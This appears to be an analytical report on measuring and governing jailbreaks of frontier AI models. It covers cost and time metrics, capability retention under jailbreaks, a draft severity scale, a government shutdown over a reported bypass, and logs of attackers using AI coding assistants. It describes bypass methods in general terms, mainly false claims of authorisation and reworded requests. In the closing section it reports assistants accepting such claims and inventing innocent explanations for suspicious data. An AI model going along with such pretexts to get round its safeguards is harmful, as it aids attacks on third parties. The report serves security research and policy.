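FAR.AI's leaderboard measures a model's security by the cost of finding a universal jailbreak. Its 360 test requests were divided equally among chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half asked for specific technical information with little legitimate use, and outside specialists reviewed these. The other half openly stated a harmful aim.

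FAR.AI built 1,000 attacks by combining known techniques at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose another 500 combinations. To save money, the team first tried each attack on a few requests, then ran only the promising attacks on all 72 requests in an area.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Cost to find one by random search |
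|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |

More than three-quarters of the expert's attacks were universal against Grok in at least one area, compared with 6% of the random ones. But the expert mostly found better ways to exploit the same weaknesses. Across the five areas, random and expert-chosen attacks on Grok and Gemini tended to do well in the same ones. A company can therefore use a low-effort random search to find where a skilled attacker is likely to succeed.

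FAR.AI calculated the $58 average by dividing its spending on queries by the number of jailbreaks it found, which implies a total of about $3,700 for the random search on Grok. The average leaves out wages and the cost of building the tool, and it applies only if the company doesn't close the attacker's account. Timm and colleagues therefore describe the costs as a way to compare models, not as what someone without their tool would pay.

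They also made a more careful estimate for an attacker who needs only one jailbreak:

cost ≈ price per attempt × attacks tried before one succeeds × attempts per attack

This version adjusts for successful attacks that are nearly the same. Ten variations on one trick expose only one weakness, and an attacker is less likely to find it than to find at least one of ten unrelated weaknesses. With the adjustment, a jailbreak for a single area cost $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini, excluding biology, where the search found none.

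Individual cost estimates depend heavily on the method used. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI publicised a cost of $24 for jailbreaking Grok on cyberattacks, but the more careful estimate is $206. The models ranked in the same order under every setting FAR.AI tried, so the ranking is more reliable than any of the cost estimates.

The $14,200 figure for Claude and GPT needs even more caution, because FAR.AI found no jailbreak whose cost it could calculate. Instead, it used the rule of three: if none of 1,000 random attacks is universal, the true share is probably below three in 1,000, so an attacker would on average have to try at least 333. FAR.AI estimated that this would cost $14,200. If it had tried twice as many attacks and still found nothing, the estimate would have roughly doubled, even though the models were the same.

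Grok and Gemini have the same $14,200 estimate in biology. All four models withstood this search, so the figure can't show which has the strongest protection there. The estimate also applies only to attacks like those in FAR.AI's collection. The team left out methods that adapt to a model's replies. These cost more to run but can be particularly effective against well-defended models.

Google DeepMind's objection that some jailbreaks are more severe than others is fair but limited. FAR.AI didn't test whether the answers were accurate or gave an attacker anything new, so its count of 249 jailbreaks for Gemini doesn't show how dangerous Gemini is. But FAR.AI used the same requests and the same judge for all four models, so differences in severity would not explain why hundreds of attacks worked on Gemini and none on Claude.

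Filters may explain part of the gap. When FAR.AI asked its questions plainly, Claude's service blocked every one before the model began to answer. Gemini's service blocked nearly all the biology questions but none about cyberattacks, and FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks for Gemini on cyberattacks but not on biology. Grok is an exception to this pattern, because its service blocked 39% of the plain chemistry questions and chemistry was still one of its weakest areas.

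### How long experts need

The UK AI Security Institute often measures a model's security by how long its experts take to break it. Davies described two models released six months apart. His team broke the first in about 10 minutes and needed more than seven hours for the second, which the institute describes as a 40-fold difference. The team has still found a way past the safeguards of every system it has tested.

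The two times measure somewhat different things. For the first model, the team used a public attack it already knew, so the 10 minutes leave out the work someone else had done to find it. The seven hours include the search for a new attack. The second company had at least made attackers do their own research, which is progress, but the times don't show that its safeguards were 40 times stronger.

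Luck also affects how long a single search takes. If experts were equally likely to find an attack at any moment and took seven hours on average, they would find one within the first hour about 13% of the time. The time depends on who is searching, too. Davies said his team's methods had become more sophisticated each time defenders improved, so a model that takes as long to break as its predecessor may be better protected. He called time "a pretty rough metric" and said the team was working on better ones.

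Later results are of the same order of magnitude. *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports* says a universal jailbreak of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took six hours. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the jailbreak got the model to produce forbidden content for every malicious request about hacking that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then changed its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the Institute from checking whether the changes worked.

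Hours of expert work and the cost of automated queries measure the effort of different kinds of attackers. FAR.AI's dollar figures are for someone with a ready-made tool and little skill, while the Institute's times are for specialists who look for jailbreaks every day. FAR.AI's tool found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5.

### How much ability survives

A jailbreak can make a model's answers worse, for example because the model has to work through a disguised request before it can start on the actual problem. Researchers call this loss the "jailbreak tax". They usually measure it on harmless test questions, whose correct answers they know, by comparing scores with and without the jailbreak:

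relative loss = (normal score − jailbroken score) ÷ normal score

A model that falls from 60% to 40% has lost 20 percentage points, or a third of its normal score.

*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the jailbreak tax for 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced red-teamers who had attacked Anthropic's working safeguards. The researchers used five multiple-choice tests of biological and scientific knowledge and reasoning. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking the questions and kept the best score, since a determined attacker would look for an effective way to ask.

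Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal score. Claude Opus 4.6, with the maximum time to think, lost 7.7%. This seems to be mainly because stronger models are better at decoding disguised requests. In one set of transcripts, Opus 4.5 could decode several disguises that Haiku could not.

The tax was higher on questions that needed more reasoning. Across all models, the average loss was 21.8% on GPQA, the difficult science test that the Institute also used, and 12.0% on a test that mainly required recall of biology. Jailbreaks that added more text also tended to cause larger losses.

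The most worrying result, which the averages obscure, came from one automated attack. It lowered Opus 4.6's score by only 2%, and on three protected models it got between 92% and 100% of a set of harmful biology requests past Anthropic's classifier. The set contained only 25 requests, but the result shows that an attacker can sometimes avoid the filters and still get good answers. Anthropic's earlier tests on Claude Opus 4 had made it look as if attackers always had to choose between the two.

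The study may understate the loss in practice. An attacker who didn't know the correct answers couldn't tell which of the ten ways of asking worked best. On a test with four options per question, a model that understood nothing would still get about a quarter right by guessing. In a preliminary experiment with a longer agentic task, several jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 by 40% on average.

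Other evidence suggests that a good jailbreak can also preserve ability on long tasks. OpenAI tested its best automated jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a set of hacking tasks that require hundreds of actions. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the model completed 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it when nothing blocked its answers.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that companies arguing a model is safe to release should not count on jailbreaks to make it less capable. All four researchers work at Anthropic, which would benefit if jailbroken models were much less useful, so their conclusion is more credible than a reassuring one would have been.

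### Grading severity

A jailbreak that takes little effort and leaves the model's ability intact may still do little harm if it gives attackers only abilities they already have. Anthropic drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale to account for this, after a reported jailbreak of Fable 5 led the US government to restrict the model. The scale scores jailbreaks used for hacking on four questions, each scored separately.

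| Part of the score | What it measures | What scores highest |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Work at the level of a specialist, with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or kinds of attack it works on | A technique that works on many of them |
| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort and skill with AI it takes to turn the technique into a working attack | A technique where the model does most of the work |
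| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | A technique that is already public |

The four scores add up to a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is supposed to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new is CJS-0, however broad or easy to find it is. Assessors can raise the calculated level but not lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak revealed one especially dangerous flaw in widely used software, or if the company had no quick way to stop it.

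Anthropic illustrates the role of capability gain with Log4Shell, a serious flaw, made public in December 2021, in a common piece of logging software. If someone had jailbroken a model that month and got it to find Log4Shell when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have been severe, because attackers would have gained a way into a great many systems. A jailbreak that gets a model to find the same flaw today is CJS-0, because every security scanner already detects it.

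Judging a jailbreak by what it adds to the tools attackers already have is sensible, and most of the demonstrations described so far included no such assessment. But the comparison can be hard to make, because assessors know which scanners are on the market but not which tools criminals or governments keep secret.

A company could also use this comparison to excuse its weak safeguards by pointing to another company's. If anyone can get the same help from Grok for $58, a jailbreak that gets it from Claude does add little harm. But every company could make the same excuse, and attackers would then keep access to all the models.

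Because the scores are added together, a point for being easy to find counts as much as a point for giving attackers new abilities. A mild jailbreak that everyone knows could therefore get the same total as a dangerous one that few people can find. The resulting level can be raised but not lowered. Raising it partly corrects for this problem, and the rule against lowering it limits a company's ability to play down a jailbreak of its own model, although someone still has to choose the original four scores. Anthropic calls the scale an early draft and has asked for criticism.

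### How two tests of GPT-5.6 Sol can disagree

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol when it tested the model in the week of 13 July 2026. But OpenAI had reported on 9 July that the UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of its testing, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks as an agent, including finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them.

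Both results can be true because the two organisations searched in different ways. FAR.AI used attacks prepared in advance and sent them through the ordinary service. The Institute's experts could change their approach after each failure, and OpenAI gave them information an outsider would not have. They could read the reasoning of the AI system that monitored the model, see the exact wording of its rules, and learn immediately how the classifiers had labelled each message.

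The safeguards had also changed between the two sets of tests. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each jailbreak that the Institute reported before the model's launch, so FAR.AI tested a system that already had the repairs. Those repairs probably didn't remove the underlying weakness, since the Institute expected further testing to turn up similar jailbreaks.

FAR.AI's cheap, ready-made attacks did not reliably break the launched product, but the Institute's experts, who had inside information, broke earlier versions. A skilled criminal without that information would probably have more success than FAR.AI's tool and less than the Institute, but neither test measured how successful such an attacker would be.

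OpenAI's own search shows that even a large amount of computing power guarantees little about a system's security. The company used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on one A100 chip, or about 80 years, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. Using the best one it found, the model initially completed 10.0% of the CyberGym tasks despite the safeguards, and none after OpenAI strengthened them. That last result applies only to the attack OpenAI had just blocked, and the Institute's experts found others within hours.

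Another OpenAI test suggests why hacking was the weak point. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the company's monitoring system caught 94.8% of high-risk biology conversations but only 80.6% of those about cybersecurity.

GPT-5.6 Sol's biology results differ for another reason. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the model answered 99% of safe biology prompts and refused 66% of high-risk ones, while the best models refused more than 90% of the high-risk prompts. FAR.AI got no harmful answers when it made its 72 biology requests plainly. The two organisations used different questions, and SecureBio tested the model before its release, so the launched version may have had stricter filters. SecureBio's test is better at showing which questions a company considers too dangerous to answer, while FAR.AI's shows whether an attacker can repeatedly get the model to answer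 them.

The results for Claude Fable 5 also look inconsistent because FAR.AI and Franco counted success differently. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak, while Franco confirmed 620 harmful answers. Franco used 7,826 requests on subjects ranging from child safety and hacking to misinformation and copyright, and he counted each success separately. FAR.AI counted an attack only if it worked on three-quarters of the requests in a heavily guarded area. A model can therefore give hundreds of harmful answers on scattered subjects even if no single attack works that broadly.

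### Results for newer models

Later OpenAI models refuse more of the requests in the company's jailbreak tests. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test set about cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also says Astra resists jailbreaks better over longer tasks.

The older model's 59% is one reason not to treat FAR.AI's finding of no universal jailbreaks as a measure of safety training alone. Sol often failed to refuse a jailbreak, and its outer safeguards probably stopped many of the answers. Astra's improvement leaves those safeguards fewer answers to stop. But that improvement was measured on OpenAI's own collection of attacks, and the published rates don't show how long an expert would need to find a new attack.

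Anthropic's newer model did worse than the one before it in Franco's tests. He ran two kinds of attack, each on all 7,826 requests, and the table shows the share of attempts that led to a confirmed harmful answer.

| Model | Attacks that adapt to refusals | A single persuasive rewrite | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.52% | 3.00% | 5.76% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 5.02% | 0.42% | 2.72% |
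| Claude Fable 5.1 | 8.75% | 7.63% | 8.19% |

Part of Fable 5's advantage came from not answering. It responded to only 56% of the adaptive attacks, while Fable 5.1 responded to 76%. When Franco counted only the attempts that got a response, the success rates were much closer, at 9.7% for Fable 5 and 12.1% for Fable 5.1. A company that reduces false positives may therefore see its attack success rate rise because the model responds more often, even if it is no worse at recognising harm.

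That doesn't explain the much larger difference in how the two models responded to persuasion. Fable 5.1 may be easier to persuade, but Franco also used a newer AI model to write the attacks against it. Better-written attacks might have persuaded Fable 5 more often too. He would need to run the new attacks on Fable 5 to separate the two explanations.

A jailbreak is also more serious when the model behind the safeguards is more capable. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (1 December 2026) reports that both models solved the Institute's hardest simulated network, which had no deliberately planted way in. The Institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test, so the result shows what an attacker could gain from a complete bypass, but not how hard one would be to achieve.

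## What happened when a jailbreak report reached the US government?

In June 2026, Amazon told the US government that its researchers had found a way past the safeguards of Claude Fable 5. The Commerce Department responded with an export control order, and Anthropic took the model offline worldwide for almost three weeks. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, calls the order the first use of export control powers to restrict an AI model. Officials and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was and had no agreed way to measure its severity.

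### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. The two share an underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a few trusted organisations for defending computer systems. In April, the company had withheld an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public because it was too good at finding software flaws, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. Anthropic was willing to release Fable 5 only because of its safeguards.

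A week before the launch, President Trump had signed an executive order creating a voluntary system in which companies could let the government examine new models for up to 30 days before release. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), officials complain that Anthropic failed to honour this order, while Anthropic says the government explicitly approved the launch. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to Anthropic says only that the government knew the date and did not object.

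Amazon called administration officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, spoke to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, so it had little financial reason to exaggerate the problem.

On Friday, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 pm and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without giving details. At 5:21 pm, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Lutnick required a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model, and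 threatened criminal and civil penalties.

US export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the country as an export, so the order also covered some of Anthropic's own staff. The company could not check users' nationalities in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone by about 10 pm. According to a US official in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Amodei called Lutnick that night after realising the models would have to go offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

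### What the researchers had found

Most public information about Amazon's report comes from Anthropic and from Katie Moussouris, head of the security company Luta Security, whom Anthropic asked to review the report. Anthropic describes a technique that got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw.

Moussouris explains in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers used open-source programs with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused when they openly asked it to look for security problems but helped when they asked differently.

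This kind of help is useful to defenders. But as Jeremy Kahn's June 2026 article in Fortune points out, a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could use the same answers to look for a way in. Testing a repair raises a similar problem, because one way to check that a flaw is gone is to try to exploit it.

The researchers used known and planted flaws, which let them check the model's answers but limited what they could learn. Mythos had alarmed people because it could find several flaws by itself and combine them into a complete attack. A test on known flaws is weak evidence that the technique could or couldn't unlock that ability in Fable 5.

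### The case for the order

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council and used to lead the administration's AI policy, gave the government's side on X on 13 June. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had got past the safeguards separating Fable 5 from the unrestricted hacking abilities of Mythos. He said that officials asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the government reluctantly imposed the controls after Amodei declined. Sacks noted that Anthropic had itself lobbied for the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon, and argued that a way to operate such a weapon was bound to be serious.

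Sacks said he believed this after talking with people inside and outside government, so his account is second-hand. Other reports support the claim that Anthropic would not withdraw the model voluntarily, but whether it also refused to fix the jailbreak is disputed. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that the company at first dismissed the issue and would do nothing, while a source close to Anthropic denied that it had refused. Anthropic had earlier estimated that many jailbreaks take one to ten days to fix, so within 90 minutes it could only have taken the model down.

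Officials could still reasonably have wanted the model offline while they investigated. The Center for AI Safety argues that Anthropic itself considered the model too dangerous to release without safeguards. If people could easily get past those safeguards, Fable 5 might pose a foreseeable risk large enough to justify government intervention if it came from any other technology. This argument's strength depends on how much of the model's ability the jailbreak unlocked.

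*Who pulls the plug* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, accuses Anthropic of inconsistency, arguing that a company can't call its model uniquely dangerous and also claim that a jailbreak of it offers no meaningful uplift. The two claims are compatible if the jailbreak reached only the model's less dangerous capabilities. But Anthropic had been warning about Mythos for months, so officials had some reason to be sceptical when the company told them not to worry.

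The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick's letter cited the danger that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere could deploy the models. Weeks earlier, the administration had objected to Anthropic giving Mythos access to a foreign telecoms company that the White House linked to the Chinese Communist Party. A source close to Anthropic said the company had withdrawn that access without being threatened with export controls. Anthropic said the White House did not mention Chinese access when the two discussed the Fable jailbreak.

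If fear of foreign access contributed to the decision, whether the order was proportionate depends on more than the severity of the jailbreak. A better classifier would only partly address that fear, since someone who obtained Mythos itself would not need to jailbreak Fable 5.

### The case against it

Anthropic called the finding a narrow jailbreak. It reported that many models less capable than Fable 5, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. It also reported that all eight models it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of an attack. The American export order could not have cut off foreign users' access to Kimi, so they would still have had this kind of help.

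The comparison is good evidence that the answers in Amazon's report gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere, although Anthropic ran the tests itself. It doesn't show what else the technique might have got Fable 5 to produce. Anthropic also played down the demonstration code by describing everything the technique unlocked as routine defensive work. Under the rules Anthropic later published for Fable 5, writing code to exploit a flaw is high-risk work that the classifiers should block. Amazon had therefore found a failure of the safeguards, whether or not it was dangerous.

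Moussouris denied that the safeguards had failed. She argued that defenders need a model that can find flaws, repair them and test the repairs, and that Amazon's researchers had only asked for this. In her view, no one could meaningfully fix the behaviour, and trying would only make the model worse at defence. She compared the order to the 2013 international export controls on "intrusion software", whose broad wording accidentally covered the work of people who report flaws and respond to attacks. She later helped negotiate exemptions for them.

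Her opinion is worth taking seriously because she has built programmes for reporting software flaws at Microsoft and the Pentagon, sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee, and was apparently the only outside expert who had read the report. But Anthropic chose her, and her account focuses on repairs and tests, where the model's behaviour is easiest to defend.

On Sunday 14 June, security professionals published an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, organised it. The letter had more than 40 signatories that evening, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), and about 100 by the time of Kahn's article on Monday. The signatories wrote that Mythos-class models were very good, but not uniquely good, at finding and exploiting flaws, and that taking them away from defenders was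 dangerous while Chinese models were improving quickly. Stamos told Virginia Business that regulation should rest on evidence, have clear definitions and apply consistently, and that this order met none of those standards.

The signatories know what defenders need, and many of them work for companies that compete with Anthropic or have no stake in it. They were less able to judge this jailbreak, because only Moussouris among them had read Amazon's report.

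Anthropic also objected to the precedent, arguing that every company's safeguards are vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, so a rule that one such jailbreak justifies a recall would stop almost all new releases. The UK AI Security Institute has found a way past the safeguards of every system it has tested, which supports the first claim. But the government didn't propose such a rule. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they had not reached the level of Mythos.

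### How the controls came off

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington, where they met officials from the Commerce Department, the National Security Agency (NSA) and other bodies. Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, went through the model's behaviour under stress line by line with government specialists. A US official told Axios that Anthropic arrived wanting to prove it had already solved the problem. The NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the Commerce Department, judged Anthropic's changes inadequate, and the company made more.

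On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a list of "trusted partners". The list had more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The permission also covered those organisations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own, according to *Commerce eased its block on Anthropic's Mythos but major questions remain* (Reddie, 2026).

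Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* noted that Lutnick did not mention Fable 5 in that letter, and the model stayed offline. Mythos 5 therefore returned first, although it had fewer safeguards. This order makes some sense because the government could approve each organisation that used Mythos 5, whereas anyone could sign up for Fable 5 and its safety depended on the filters.

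Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's products worldwide on 1 July and to other companies' cloud services soon after. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved organisations.

### The repair

Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but produces more false positives. The figure covers only that technique, not reworded versions of it. The product still passes blocked requests to Claude Opus 4.8.

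Anthropic had found that Opus 4.8, among other models, could identify the same flaws and write the same demonstration, so the repair does little to keep this kind of help from attackers. Its main benefit is that attackers can no longer easily use the technique to reach capabilities that Fable 5 has and Opus 4.8 lacks. That would be a real gain if the technique could have unlocked more than Amazon's researchers showed, but almost none if Anthropic was right that it couldn't.

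Moussouris had predicted that a fix would weaken the model for defenders, and early reports supported her. According to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, some users complained within days that Fable 5 had become more restrictive about coding, and Anthropic promised to get better at telling misuse from legitimate requests. Moussouris wrote on 2 July that the company was still slowing defenders down. Anthropic did not give a false positive rate when it announced the classifier, so it is unclear how much the fix weakened the model for defenders.

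Anthropic also reported that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old safeguards, whose failure had prompted the order, and the new ones, and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is hard to reconcile with the official's account that CAISI rejected Anthropic's first changes, unless its researchers considered the safeguards strong in general but weak against this technique.

A statement from CAISI itself would help settle the matter, but the Center for AI Safety reports that, days after the executive order, administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations of AI models. The public has therefore heard about CAISI's favourable judgement from the company it was testing, and about its unfavourable one from an unnamed official.

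### The promises

*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Lutnick lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on rules for releasing these and future models, and report malicious activity. He kept the right to reimpose them if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises.

Anthropic published a longer list of commitments. When a new model significantly advances abilities that matter to national security, Anthropic will give the government early access to the model and its safeguards, and its staff will help test them. The company will quickly tell officials about significant jailbreaks and let them test the fixes. It will also provide staff and computing power for joint research and work towards a voluntary security standard for the industry. It is setting up a team to handle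 reports from outsiders and watch for new jailbreaks around the clock.

Some of this was already happening. Anthropic had worked with the government on pre-release testing for almost two years, and government testers had examined Fable 5 before its launch. Early access evidently did not prevent the dispute, because the two sides could still disagree about how serious a jailbreak was. After the order, Anthropic wrote a draft severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google that addresses this problem more directly.

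Anthropic's cooperation is also poor evidence that it came to agree with the government about the jailbreak. Bove points out that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors would worry about a government that could switch off its best products.

### Two ways to judge the same jailbreak

Officials judged the jailbreak by what the model could do without its safeguards, while Anthropic judged it by what the model had done in Amazon's tests. The government's approach makes almost any bypass of a very capable model look like an emergency, even if it yields only help that is available elsewhere. Anthropic's approach can miss the danger of a technique that researchers have tried only on easy problems.

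A better assessment would have tried the technique on flaws that weaker models can't find. Finding them with Fable 5 would have shown that the jailbreak was serious, while a refusal or failure would have given Anthropic's view much stronger support. The testers could also have tried variations on the technique and given the same tasks to other companies' models.

CNAS proposes that CAISI and the NSA routinely reproduce each reported jailbreak, test it on models across the industry and grade it on four points. Three of the points resemble parts of Anthropic's draft scale, and the fourth is whether the jailbreak works for long tasks as well as single answers. The government would then choose a response to match the grade, from asking for a repair to checking users' identities or closing public access. A government grade would be more independent than one from a company judging its own product.

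A short shutdown can be justified before anyone knows how serious a jailbreak is, because testing takes time and an attacker might use the jailbreak in the meantime. The shutdown is easier to defend if the government sets a date for reviewing it and tells the company what would end it, whereas Lutnick's order applied "until further notice".

The government handled OpenAI's next model differently, asking the company to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first. OpenAI did so, then released it widely in July. Before the launch, OpenAI worked to block universal jailbreaks that UK testers had found, which were broader than the one reported in Fable 5. Catching problems before release is much less disruptive than withdrawing a model that people already rely on. But without a published standard, other companies can't tell which jailbreaks would delay a launch and which would lead to a shutdown.

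### What the public record lacks

On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House of Representatives sent Lutnick 12 questions in their *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (2026). They asked what evidence there was of a military intelligence risk, who had tested the model, whether other models had the same ability and what Anthropic had to do to get the controls lifted. They wanted answers by 26 June.

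Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, left much of this unresolved when he testified to a House committee in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that he said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that assessing models was CAISI's job. He confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order and said the law didn't require them to.

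A US official told Axios that the government had run its own tests, but did not say whether it had finished them before issuing the order. Amazon called on Thursday evening, and Lutnick's letter arrived on Friday afternoon. Unless officials already knew about the technique, they had less than a day to test it.

The legal basis is also uncertain. Lutnick relied on a 2018 law about exporting new technologies, but export control experts said in a Reuters report carried by Dawn that the export rules don't cover remote access over the internet, which is how people use these models. Anthropic complied without challenging the legal basis in court. Kessler told the committee that AI companies now know his bureau can restrict their models if they don't follow the executive order's process, which makes that process less voluntary than it appears.

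It is also unclear how the report reached the government. Kahn wrote that no one had explained why Amazon tested Fable 5 or when it first told Anthropic, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic had a chance to fix the jailbreak before officials heard about it. The concerns of the five other companies that called are unknown too.

With the test results unreleased, some people have become suspicious of the government's motives. Earlier in the year, the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. According to Mishcon de Reya, a federal judge found that the government's measures in that dispute appeared designed to punish the company. Sacks and a White House official said the Fable order was unrelated to the dispute. They could make that easier to believe by releasing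 the test results, with any dangerous details removed.

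## Do real attackers use these methods?

Criminals, government hackers and a terrorist group have got past the safeguards of commercial AI models, often by lying about who they were or why they were asking. There is much less evidence of harmful prompt injection. Researchers have found thousands of planted instructions on public websites, but most are meant to confuse, detect or turn away AI systems, and the researchers identified no victims.

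### Logs from attackers' machines

AI coding assistants leave a record of their users' requests on the computers where they run. Talos, Cisco's threat research group, collected such records left by attackers. Nick Biasini of Talos said in Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) that the attackers had exposed the files online by mistake.

Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this*, published in August 2026, describes the logs as "a significant corpus" without giving a total. It covers about ten cases in some detail. One case had five sessions with an AI assistant and another had 64. A third had only two sessions, but the assistant took more than 4,200 actions across them.

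Most of the time, the attackers told the model they had permission, and it did what they asked. Some claimed to own the equipment they were attacking, while others said they were taking part in a hacking competition or a programme that pays for reports of software flaws. The attackers rarely needed a clever jailbreak. Talos found no sophisticated encoding in the logs and saw the same pattern across different companies' models.

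In one case, an operator wanted to send messages to millions of old email addresses to find out which still worked. The assistant objected that the recipients had never signed up with his company and that the plan was close to phishing. When he replied that they were former users of his service, the assistant accepted this without evidence and withdrew its objection. The names of the data files suggested that the addresses came from other companies' customers, but the assistant made up an innocent explanation for them.

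Models refused some requests. One person with little programming knowledge, who seemed to control almost 2,000 Android televisions, asked an assistant for a tool to flood websites with traffic. The assistant began to resist only after building a basic version. In another case, an assistant would not run an attack on a live website without written authorisation, and declined to make a fake personnel form for stealing passwords. A Spanish-speaking hacker argued at length with a model that refused, then switched to one without restrictions, which did the work.

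Talos concludes that safeguards accomplished little even when they engaged. That seems slightly too harsh, since refusals delayed some attackers and blocked particular steps in its own examples. Talos found that claiming to have permission usually worked, but it doesn't report how many requests the models refused, so this finding can't be converted into an attack success rate.

The attackers' results varied with their skill. One experienced group broke into a series of organisations, mainly in Southeast Asia, with little sign that any model refused. A less skilled French-speaking operator used AI-built software against a list of 9,180 internet-connected systems and collected information from 54 of them. Talos recovered none of this operator's conversations with the model, so it is unclear whether the model ever refused. Another operator's AI assistant tried about 1.9 million passwords without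 a successful login.

Some of the people in the logs may not have been criminals. Talos judged that one was probably a legitimate researcher, and it often couldn't tell whether others had real clients or had invented them to persuade the model. A model has even less information than Talos had. Biasini had hoped for better protection, but Axios reports that he also thought the models were in a difficult position because they have to help professional security testers.

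Another security company, Oasis Security, analysed logs from a separate attack on Mexican government-related organisations. Its report, *Uncovering Claude-Assisted Attacks on Mexico* (2026), describes attempts to jailbreak Claude during the campaign, which collected about 150 gigabytes of sensitive data. The size of the theft doesn't show how much the attackers could have stolen without Claude.

These logs support the demonstrators' warning that false context is a practical danger. They are much weaker evidence that criminals already use poetry or automated search. Attackers have little reason to try elaborate methods while a one-line lie works, but they might turn to them if companies made such lies less effective.

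### The espionage campaign of 2025

A government-backed group also falsely claimed to have permission. In November 2025, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* described how the company had found and stopped a group using Claude to break into other organisations' computers. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that had posed as a cybersecurity firm testing defences, according to *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large-scale AI-orchestrated cyberattack* by the law firm Paul, Weiss.

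The group tried to get into about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and breached a small number of them (Qasim, 2025, *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign*). Anthropic's monitoring detected the campaign, but only after the group had breached some of these organisations.

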